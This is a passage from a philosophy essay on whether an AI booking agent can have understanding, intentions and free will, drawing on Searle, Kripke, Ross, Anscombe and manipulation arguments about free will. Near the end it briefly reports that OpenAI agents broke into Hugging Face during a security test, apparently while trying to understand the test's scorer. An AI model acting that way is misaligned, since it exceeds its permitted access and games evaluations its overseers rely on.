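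The man's ignorance is even weaker evidence about a language model. A model with a trillion weights, all in use, needs about two trillion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation a second, a person would take about 63,000 years to produce one. Even if speed makes no difference in principle, as Searle could reply, we have little idea whether such a process would involve understanding, and asking the person doing the sums wouldn't tell us.

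Another reply puts the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols connect to things in the world. Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and others move the legs, but to him they are all just Chinese symbols he doesn't understand. He also points out that this reply concedes that symbols alone are not enough for understanding.

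The concession matters less for the booking program than for a program that only answers questions about stories. The booking program's symbols for fares come from the railway's website, and other symbols cause the railway to issue a ticket. Searle tests such connections by asking what the man inside would know about them. But if the connections themselves help give the symbols their meaning, this is the wrong test, because a nerve cell behind the eye doesn't know what it is connected to either. Keshet thinks language models' connections to the world still fall short. Models trained only on text define each token by its relations to other tokens, and models that also take in images often rely too heavily on the text. Since this criticism is about how well the connections work, engineers could in principle answer it by improving them.

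### Derived intentionality in people

Searle says that a computer's apparent intentionality is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". If so, it is derived, like the meaning of ink on paper, while the intentionality of a person's thoughts is intrinsic and does not depend on an interpreter. Keshet illustrates the difference with a thermometer that shows 22°C and a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the temperature is really 15°C, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken, because the reading meant nothing to it.

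Dennett replied in the 1980s that human intentionality is derived too. He describes a drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. If a metal disc of the right size produces the same state, the machine has made an error. Its owner then moves it to Panama, where people use quarter-balboas, which also produce that state. The state now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and accepting an American quarter would be an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks our own states are no different, because natural selection gave them their functions and there is no deeper fact about what they mean.

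A defender of Searle can answer that natural selection doesn't interpret anything, so it doesn't give our thoughts meaning the way a reader gives meaning to ink. This is true, but if a process without an interpreter can produce states with meaning, training might do so too. No developer assigned a meaning to the booking program's price state or needs to know that it exists. If the state came to influence purchases because it indicated low prices, as in Dretske's account of learning, then whatever meaning it has does not come from an interpreter, as ink's does. The words in the program's messages do have derived meaning, because English speakers gave them their meanings before anyone trained the program.

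Unlike Keshet's thermometer, the program may also be able to treat a figure as an error, at least to some extent. When it finds that a £35 fare is out of date, it can discard the old figure, check what else depended on it and choose again. Searle would say that this is only more symbol manipulation, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement about his third premise.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher James Ross argued that no purely physical thing can even add. His argument is a modern version of the Thomist claim that no physical process can fix what a thought means. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, reasons as follows:

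1. Some thinking has one definite form. Someone who adds two numbers is adding, not doing something that only resembles it.
2. No physical process has one definite form of this kind, because it always fits several incompatible functions equally well.
3. So this thinking is not wholly a physical process.

He says the same about any pattern of causes among physical states, so the argument also applies to functionalism.

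For the second premise, Ross draws on an example Saul Kripke published in 1982. Kripke invented a function called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all her past answers fit quus as well as plus. She will say that 68 and 57 make 125, but Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her past shows that she meant plus all along.

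We can ask the same about the booking program when it adds a fare to the other costs of a trip.

| Costs | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| £35 fare and £12 taxi | £47 | £47 |
| £35 fare and £21 taxi | £56 | £56 |
| £35 fare and £90 hotel | £125 | £5 |

If the program computed quus, it would calculate the cost of the slow train and a hotel as £5, and would choose them over the £110 fast train. One test with a hotel would reveal this. But we could define another function that differs from plus only above £10 million, and no test on real journeys would rule it out. Ross uses a function that gives different results only after the expected life of the universe.

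An engineer would probably look at the circuits, which seem to compute plus if they add digit by digit and carry, with nothing in them about 57 or £10 million. But for large enough numbers, any real computer runs out of memory or breaks. Kripke argues that we can call such results malfunctions only if we already know which function the machine is supposed to compute, and we know that from its designers. Ross agrees that even the most detailed description of a mechanism leaves the function open. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function it is, while Ross concludes that the machine "adds the way puppets walk", meaning that it isn't adding at all.

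Brains are physical too, so if Ross's argument works, they can't add either. Ross accepts this. He thinks that people do add, and so are not merely physical. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that brains can reason and computers can't.

Someone defending a physical view of the mind might say that people only simulate addition too, just as real doors are only roughly rectangular. Ross answers that this would destroy logic. Suppose someone reasons, "If it is Friday, the fast train is full; it is Friday; therefore the fast train is full." Her reasoning is valid because no argument of that form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If her reasoning only approximated that form, it might fail in some other case, so it wouldn't be valid. Ross also thinks the reply is self-defeating, because we have to know exactly what addition is to say that we never really add, and defining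 it would already involve thinking in a definite form.

This does show that a person can't coherently deny that her own words have any definite meaning, but not that something immaterial gives them that meaning. Kripke's question about what makes an act one of adding and not of quadding also applies to an immaterial act of thought. Ross says that the whole function is present in the single act, but this only restates what he needed to explain.

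Kripke suggested on Wittgenstein's behalf that we should look beyond the individual. People who learn to add accept correction from one another, and a shop assistant who charged £5 for goods priced at £68 and £57 would soon be corrected. A program could take part in the same practice. Ross could object that the corrections are also finite, and so fit some deviant function. But if no finite practice can be enough, we need to know how an immaterial mind would do better. In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Feser (2013) defends the argument against several critics and fills in parts that Ross left sketchy.

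Ross also distinguishes adding from estimating or following a routine. This would exclude Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59, but it also seems to exclude the carrying method children learn at school. He would presumably say that an adult who carries the 1 understands what she is doing.

### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe held that acting intentionally requires knowing what you are doing. In *Intention* (1957), she says that an action is intentional if we can ask "Why?" about it and expect a reason. The question doesn't apply if the person didn't know she was doing it, or found out only by observing herself. For example, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. He is then intentionally sawing a plank, but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

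She calls this knowledge "without observation" because someone writing a letter doesn't have to watch their hand to know what they are doing. The answers to "Why?" often form a series. In her main example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside.

Another of her examples is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Our knowledge of our own intentional actions resembles the shopping list.

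Davidson challenged the idea that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing. A man who presses hard on a pad to make ten carbon copies may doubt that the tenth is coming out. If it does, he made ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was making ten. At most, he has to know what he is trying to do. A booking program is in a similar position when it requests the last cheap seat and can't find out whether the request went through.

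We can use the shopping list to design a test. Suppose the program writes "buy the slow train" in its notes, but a tester has altered the purchase tool to return a ticket for the fast one. If the program changes the note to "bought the fast train" and moves on, the note was only a record. If it cancels the ticket and tries again, the note was working as an intention does. A thermostat also acts to make the room match its setting, so the tester should look for Anscombe's series of purposes too. Before the program has written any plan, she could ask why it is searching the timetable, and then why it wants the thing it names. She could then remove one of the later purposes, for example by saying that the user no longer needs to be in Edinburgh, and see whether the program abandons the steps that served it.

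It is harder to test whether an AI system meets the requirement of knowing what it is doing without observing itself. A program that learns what it is doing by rereading its own log relies on observation, as a detective following someone does. Experiments in which researchers insert states into models suggest that some models have limited access to their own processing, but not that they know why they are acting.

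Some philosophers also require an agent to take its reason to be a reason, the way Kant's rational being understands a rule as one it has reason to follow. Keshet says that language models never do this. The program wouldn't meet the requirement just by adding "a low fare is a reason to buy" to its notes. Lewis Carroll showed why in an 1895 dialogue. A tortoise accepts an argument's premises but not its conclusion, so Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts that too but still won't draw the conclusion, and so on without end. At some point a thinker has to move from premises to conclusion without first needing another premise that links them.

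Taking something to be a reason may depend partly on how one uses it. A tester could tell the program that another assistant bought a cheap ticket that made a traveller miss a funeral, and ask whether the low price justified the purchase. She could then give the program a similar choice. If it criticised the other assistant but made the same purchase, its judgement about reasons would have no influence on what it does. Even a consistent program might not have a general concept of a reason. But a three-year-old who puts on a coat because she is cold probably doesn't have one either, and we don't usually deny that she has a reason.

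### Experience and choice

A critic could accept all these test results and still say that nothing matters to the program or means anything to it, because it isn't conscious. This thought underlies MacBride's objection that List's agent might be unable to choose.

MacBride argues that an observer can't settle what someone means, using an example from W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and the linguist can't determine which by observation. MacBride also argues that experience makes meaning definite, using the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's, whom he calls Pierre. Pierre had to decide whether to stay with his bereaved mother or join the Free French to avenge his brother. MacBride thinks that Pierre knows what "I love my mother" means because he knows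 what it is like to care for her, and that no description could replace that experience.

MacBride admits that the argument depends on the disputed theory that experience determines what thoughts are about. The rabbit example makes this theory look doubtful, because seeing a rabbit presumably looks the same as seeing the parts of a rabbit joined together, so how it looks doesn't settle which of them one is thinking about. Kripke similarly argues that even if thinking "plus" came with a special feeling, the feeling wouldn't help anyone work out whether to answer 125 or 5 when adding 68 and 57. The case of Pierre is more persuasive, but it mainly shows that experience helps people judge how much an outcome matters to them. A decision about train tickets may need little such experience, at least when the program makes it for somebody else.

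List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. He seems right that it isn't sufficient. His example is a machine that has experiences but never chooses or controls anything. To show that consciousness isn't necessary, he argues that a philosophers' "zombie", an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no experiences, could have goals, options and control over its actions. But this assumes that a being without experiences can have beliefs and goals, which MacBride denies. List recognises that consciousness would be necessary for free will if intentional agency required it, but he prefers to define agency without that requirement so that the connection remains an open question.

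Psychology gives List some support. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that psychologists often refer to unconscious attitudes and motives, and that researchers explain the behaviour of insects in psychological terms without assuming that insects are conscious. So a state can probably guide an action without being conscious at the time. But the people in the human examples are conscious in other ways, and a critic can say that their unconscious states depend on that consciousness for their meaning.

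### Between denial and full attribution

Shevlin sets aside consciousness and the more demanding theories of meaning, and asks what we can still say about language models. He discusses the view that they are mindless machines and two intermediate positions. The table applies these three views, along with full attribution of mental states, to the statement that the program bought a ticket for the slow train because it was cheaper.

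| Position | What it implies about the statement |
|---|---|
| Mindless machine | False, and people shouldn't say it |
| Mere roleplay | False, but useful for predicting what the program will do |
| Minimal cognitive agent | Could be true, if the program has states enough like beliefs and desires |
| Full attribution | True in the same sense as it would be of a person |

People often defend the first position by saying that a model only predicts the next token. Shevlin replies that this is one level of description among several, and that a complete account of someone's nerve cells wouldn't show that she has no beliefs. He thinks the argument is right that some mental concepts depend on the underlying mechanism. For example, about 4 per cent of people report having little or no mental imagery. Many of them can still work out how an object would look after being rotated, but we say that they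 do this without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. Shevlin calls concepts like imagery "deep", and concepts like belief, which depend mostly on stable patterns of behaviour, "shallow".

The roleplay view deals well with strange claims models make about themselves. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small vending business in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. We can treat this as a character's line. But when an actor's character gets angry, we explain it by the actor's real intention to portray anger. If the booking program only plays an assistant who wants to save money, something must still keep track of fares, detect changes and adjust the plan. Shevlin thinks this is hard to explain without attributing some beliefs and goals to the system itself.

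The third position is that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. Some theories of belief would rule even this out. One says that evidence against a belief must put the believer in an unpleasant state that motivates them, which a language model is unlikely to have. Shevlin suggests that this may be a feature of human belief rather than of belief in general, just as insects see with a different kind of light-sensitive cell from ours. He proposes describing beliefs along several dimensions, such as how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs and how much emotion they carry. Human beliefs vary along these dimensions too. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't work out what else would follow.

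Whether the program acts for reasons then depends on whether acting for a reason is a shallow concept or a deep one. Searle, Ross and MacBride all treat it as deep, but Searle thinks it requires the causal powers of a brain, Ross an immaterial act, and MacBride conscious experience. Someone who is not convinced by any of these requirements can say that the program believes the slow train is cheaper and buys that ticket for that reason, and still deny that it would be disappointed to learn that it had overpaid.

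## Goals given by a maker

Suppose the booking program does believe that the slow train is cheaper and buys a ticket for that reason. It is still looking for a cheap train only because a user asked for one and developers trained it to do what users ask. Many people think the program therefore can't be a free cause, because it pursues goals that others gave it, whereas a person who saves money has decided to save it.

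This objection is separate from the objection that the program is deterministic. If an engineer gave the program a physically random source, it might be able to buy either ticket, but either purchase would still serve a goal that came from someone else.

### Beds, arrows and saws

In *Physics*, Aristotle separates things that exist by nature from products of art. Animals, plants, earth and fire have a source of change and rest within themselves, but a bed, as a bed, does not. A dropped bed falls only because it is made of heavy material. Aristotle reports Antiphon's argument that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood put out a shoot, the shoot would grow into wood, not another bed.

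By this standard, a computer warms the room by nature and books trains by art. But the comparison with a bed is only partly fair, because a bed's shape does nothing by itself, while the arrangement of the program's weights leads from a list of fares to a purchase. Aristotle also argues that a thing's nature is its form more than its material. The program differs from an animal mainly in where its form came from, since an animal gets its form from parents of the same kind, while the program, like a bed, gets its form from people who make it.

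The best-known image for this objection comes from Aquinas's *Summa* article *Whether it is proper to the rational nature to act for an end?* He says that a man moves himself towards an end, while an arrow reaches its target because an archer directs it there. He thinks everything without reason is like the arrow, including animals, which can't direct anything to an end because they don't understand it as an end. He adds that a person who acts at someone else's command need not know the end either. For example, a courier with a sealed letter may not know what it is for.

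A program told only to buy a seat on the 9.15 is in the courier's position. If the user instead tells it about her interview and leaves it to find a suitable train, it has to relate means to an end, or at least do something that looks like it. For Aquinas, the arrow is deficient because it doesn't direct anything, not because the archer chose its target. He thinks people are free even though they don't choose their last end either.

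Aquinas deals with the origin of our ends more directly in Question 24 of *De Veritate*. An objector argues that whatever moves something while being moved is an instrument, and that an instrument isn't free because it acts only as someone uses it. The objector concludes that the human mind isn't free, since it acts only when God moves it. Aquinas replies that "instrument" has two senses. In the strict sense, the user gives the instrument no source of movement of its own, as when a carpenter moves a saw. In the looser sense, an instrument is anything that moves something else and is moved by something. Such an instrument can still move itself, and Aquinas says that the human mind does.

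Unlike a saw, which a carpenter has to push at every stroke, the booking program keeps producing purchases after its developers stop working on it, because of something training left in it. Aquinas's falling stone, which got its heaviness from whatever produced it, is an intermediate case between the saw and the mind. He says such bodies are moved "by means of themselves but not by themselves". The program could be like the stone, but to show that it is, a Thomist has to show that it cannot judge its own judgement. Showing that its ends came from a maker isn't enough, because the stone and the human mind both received what they have from another.

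A Thomist might answer that God is a special kind of mover. Aquinas says that God works in each agent according to that agent's own way of acting, as a first cause works through a secondary cause, whereas a developer is only one created cause acting on another. This difference may be a reason to doubt that developers could make a free cause, but it doesn't show that the obstacle is having ends given by a maker.

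### Professor Plum and Ernie

Modern philosophers have turned the objection into an argument against compatibilism, with scientists or a goddess as the maker. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom describes Professor Plum, who is considering killing a man called White for selfish reasons. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning more egoistic than it would have been, knowing that he will then decide to kill White, which he does. The decision fits his character, since he is often selfish, and his desire to kill is one he wants to have. He would have refrained if his reasons had been different in certain ways.

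Pereboom uses numbers to show that the button doesn't give Plum an irresistible urge. The neuroscientists induce 15 units of egoism, the minimum needed in the circumstances for Plum to decide to kill White. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, the decision would have taken 16 units, so he would have left White alone. Plum therefore still responds to his situation, but he doesn't seem responsible for his decision.

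This is the first of four cases. The right-hand column of the table gives a rough counterpart of each for the booking program.

| Case | Why Plum reasons so selfishly | Why the program prefers a certain train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates | A researcher alters its activations just before the purchase |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | Developers trained it to favour a railway that pays them commission |
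| 3 | He grew up in a selfish society | It learned the preference from what people had written |
| 4 | Ordinary causes, with no manipulator | It learned by accident to favour the first train listed |

Pereboom argues that no difference between neighbouring cases affects responsibility, so if Plum isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the fourth, where he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determine his decision in all four cases.

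The American philosopher Alfred Mele needs only two people. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years' time. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she creates a zygote that will grow into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his zygote came about in the usual way. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the common form of such arguments:

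1. The manipulated person is neither free nor responsible.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility separates that person from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible.

Ernie and Bernie are both determined causes, so neither is a free cause as defined here. The argument is about whether they have the less demanding freedom that compatibilists defend.

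The claim that a program can't be free because its makers gave it its goals relies on something like the first premise. If the second premise is also true, the objection applies equally to people who are determined. Hallman (2023) accepts this result, arguing that neither an AI system nor a determined human being would have free will, because there is no relevant difference between them. So a critic who wants to deny freedom only to the program has to reject the second premise or show that people are not determined.

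Manipulation may take away responsibility even when people's actions are not determined. De Marco and Cyr discuss the case of Paru, a kind woman. Overnight, manipulators replace her character with a murderous one. The next day she kills Peter, though until the last moment she could have killed his twin or fainted instead, given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Many people would still say that she wasn't responsible. If they are right, giving an AI system a random source wouldn't remove the worry about its program either.

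### Accepting that the designed agent is free

Some compatibilists reply that Plum and Ernie are responsible after all, which philosophers call a hard-line reply. De Marco and Cyr cite Harry Frankfurt, who held that how freely someone acts depends on what is going on in him around the time of the action, not on the origin of the conditions that lead him to choose.

Michael McKenna makes the reply easier to accept by taking Pereboom's cases in reverse order, starting with the ordinary determined Plum. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to say that this Plum isn't responsible, so she should suspend judgement. If the four cases don't differ in any way that matters, she should also suspend judgement about the Plum whom neuroscientists manipulate. McKenna also points to real people, such as some new parents and religious converts, who report that their values changed suddenly without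 their having planned it.

Pereboom starts with the case of the neuroscientists because he thinks people who consider only ordinary determined agents tend not to face up to what determinism implies, and he hopes this case will make it plainer. He also says that intuitions about ordinary cases shouldn't get special weight. But the same could be said of intuitions about strange cases, so McKenna's order seems as fair as his. This leaves the dispute unsettled, and Pereboom admits that he couldn't call a compatibilist irrational for having different intuitions.

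If the hard line is right, nobody can show that a trained model lacks freedom simply by describing its training. We would have to find out what it can do now, for example whether it drops a goal when it learns that the goal no longer helps the user. A less welcome consequence is that if the company retrained the booking program overnight to favour a railway that pays commission, the program would be just as free the next morning as it was the day before.

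### Looking for a difference

That consequence is harder to accept when the same thing happens to a person. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, take two examples from Mele. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had mixed feelings about cruelty, and he set out to get rid of them. Sally is one of the gentlest people on earth until psychologists erase her values while she sleeps and give her Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, and does so that afternoon. Most people would blame Chuck for a murder he commits, but wouldn't blame Sally for killing George.

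One explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to assess her own values and decide which to keep. This would also apply to the retrained program if it had some ability to assess its goals, because the overnight retraining would have bypassed that ability. The program's original training did not, at least at the start, because the program had no such ability yet. The explanation also doesn't help with Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any abilities to bypass.

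In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that a movement isn't an exercise of the victim's own agency when its causes run through another agent's interference, as they do in Pereboom's first case. Ordinary deterministic causes don't undermine agency in this way. On this account, a purchase that a researcher produced by reversing the program's price state wouldn't be an exercise of the program's own agency, but purchases after ordinary training might be.

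Other philosophers think the difference lies in the manipulator's will. Robyn Repko Waller argues that someone deserves less praise or blame for an act if another agent effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless the person got that agent to intend it. This view treats Ernie and Bernie differently, because nobody intended what Bernie did. But it also applies to a man who eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it. A user who asks for a cheap ticket intends the purchase and brings it about by asking, so the program would be less responsible for it, as would a human travel agent.

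De Marco and Cyr's best objection concerns manipulators who get the wrong result. Suppose the psychologists meant Sally to kill George, but they made a slight error and she killed another neighbour, Henry. She seems no more responsible for this murder than for the one they planned. Training can go wrong in the same way, since developers who reward a program for buying low fares may end up with one that buys a ticket for the first train on the list. If the makers' intention took away the program's freedom, it would be freer when it bought an expensive ticket by mistake than when it bought a cheap one as they had hoped.

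### Evolution, parents and trainers

Dennett replies that all of us got our ends from elsewhere. In the same essay as the drinks machine that moved to Panama, he imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must hibernate until then. She builds a robot to carry her capsule, find energy and avoid danger. The robot's ends come from hers, but because she can't foresee what it will meet, she has to let it work out its own plans, some of which may not suit her. Dennett thinks we are in the robot's position, because natural selection built us as machines for preserving our genes and we still have purposes of our own.

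Upbringing then adds goals that no gene specifies, such as keeping promises or supporting a football team. List doesn't require a free agent to have controlled any of this.

Trainers have intentions and evolution doesn't, which is the obvious reply to Dennett, but several cases suggest that this difference can't support the whole objection. Parents intend their children to become honest, and we don't think an honest adult is unfree because the parents succeeded. In another variant of Sally's case, an electromagnetic storm changes a woman called Natalie in the way the psychologists changed Sally. Nobody intended this, but many people would excuse Natalie too. Xiaofei Liu thinks such cases favour explanations that mention a manipulator, while De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, concludes that they give a defender of the bypassing explanation no reason to switch.

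Gideon Yaffe finds a better difference in the way a manipulator keeps correcting the victim. He imagines a captor who confines a child in a dark room to make him docile towards a monarch, and who corrects him whenever he shows signs of developing differently. Another child becomes equally docile through bad luck, but nobody would have corrected him if something had made him develop differently. Yaffe says that "fewer lives are available" to the first child.

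Training fits this description closely. Developers adjust the weights whenever outputs stray from what the graders reward, and they can retrain a released model that behaves in ways they dislike. Evolution never corrects an individual in this way. Parents do correct their children, but they usually lose the power to do so as the children grow up.

But Ernie still seems unfree if Diana dies as soon as she has made the zygote, so the feeling doesn't depend on her correcting him. Being ready to correct someone doesn't seem to matter either. In a well-known kind of example from Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain and will step in if he is about to make the wrong choice. The man makes the right one without any help, and many philosophers think he is responsible for it. Similarly, a developer who would have retrained the program for choosing the fast train, but never needed to, had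 no part in its choosing the slow one.

Developers also have much less control than Diana. She foresaw what Ernie would do 30 years later, but they can't predict which ticket their program will buy for an unfamiliar journey. Like her, they want a certain kind of result, but they resemble evolution in not designing the steps that lead to it.

A maker's intention may matter more for who is entitled to blame the agent than for whether the agent is free. Patrick Todd imagines a God who designs a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will kill someone for selfish reasons. It would be strange for this God to blame Ernie. Todd takes this as evidence against compatibilism, but his critics answer that God's own part in the murder could explain the strangeness. Similarly, it would be strange for a company that trained its program to favour a certain railway to blame the program for an overpriced ticket,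 whether or not the program had free will.

### Revising given ends

Some people would withdraw the objection if a system could revise its own goals. Chuck's case explains the appeal of this view, as we blame him partly because he helped make himself the kind of person he is.

Sally's case shows why being able to review one's ends may not be enough. When she notices her strange new desire, she reflects on it, judges correctly that it fits her values, and finds no good reason against it. But the psychologists supplied those values, so her review only confirms their work. A program that examined its preference for one railway might approve it in the same way if its training had also shaped the standard it used to judge that preference.

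A review could do more if its standards conflicted with the aim under review. Suppose training gave the booking program two aims, keeping costs down and serving the user's interests. After the user misses an interview, the program might decide that low fares matter only when they help her, and stop looking for them when they don't. Its developers supplied both aims but may not have ranked them. The new ranking would then depend partly on the program's own earlier judgements, much as Chuck's character depends on his. A tester would want to check that the change lasts and that it affects journeys quite unlike the one that prompted it.

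People revise their ends in much the same way. Someone gives up an ambition because it is making her children unhappy, and she didn't choose from nothing to care about them. So pointing to revision could answer a critic who thinks that people's ends are their own and a program's can never be, but not Pereboom, who would ask what determined the revision.

New subgoals are easily mistaken for new ends. Voyager, the Minecraft agent Martela discusses, sets its own tasks, but it does so to follow its developers' general instruction to discover as many different things as possible. It decides to find wood as a means to that end, much as a builder decides to lay foundations for a house that a client ordered.

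### Acting only when prompted

The philosopher Sven Nyholm makes the related objection that AI systems don't act on their own. In a passage List quotes, he says we should think of human-robot collaborations in which people "initiate, supervise, and manage the agency of their robotic collaborators". For instance, a self-driving car goes nowhere until someone gives it a destination.

List replies that agency can lie dormant between requests, as it does in a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone assigned to watch a coastline for a long time. It has to assess threats that nobody defined in advance and decide how to respond. He would say that the drone takes initiatives, and that the capacity for initiative comes in degrees, depending on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are.

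He is right that needing a request doesn't make something unfree. A taxi driver may wait all morning for a passenger and then choose the route herself. Starting without a request doesn't prove much either, because an engineer could have a timer run the booking program every day at six. The stronger part of Nyholm's objection is that people also supervise and manage what the system does after it starts.

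That part has become less true as language-model agents have taken on longer tasks. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that its tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate.

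The 16 hours are how long the work would take a person, not how long the model ran. A user still has reason to check the results of a model that fails half the time. Above all, METR chose the tasks. Its measurement shows how much work a model can do after one instruction, which counts against the idea that someone must manage every step. It is not evidence that the model would have started any of this work, or wanted it done, if nobody had asked.

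Unrequested acts are better evidence of initiative, but they don't always show that an AI has a new goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a security test went well beyond their task. But if METR is right that they were mainly trying to understand the test's scorer, their goal still arose from the test they were given.

A tester could come closer to Antiphon's planted bed by leaving the booking program running with a budget and its tools but no task. If it did nothing, that would support Nyholm, at least for this program. If it started looking up fares, she could change what was on sale and see whether it was pursuing anything in particular or only repeating what it had done in training.
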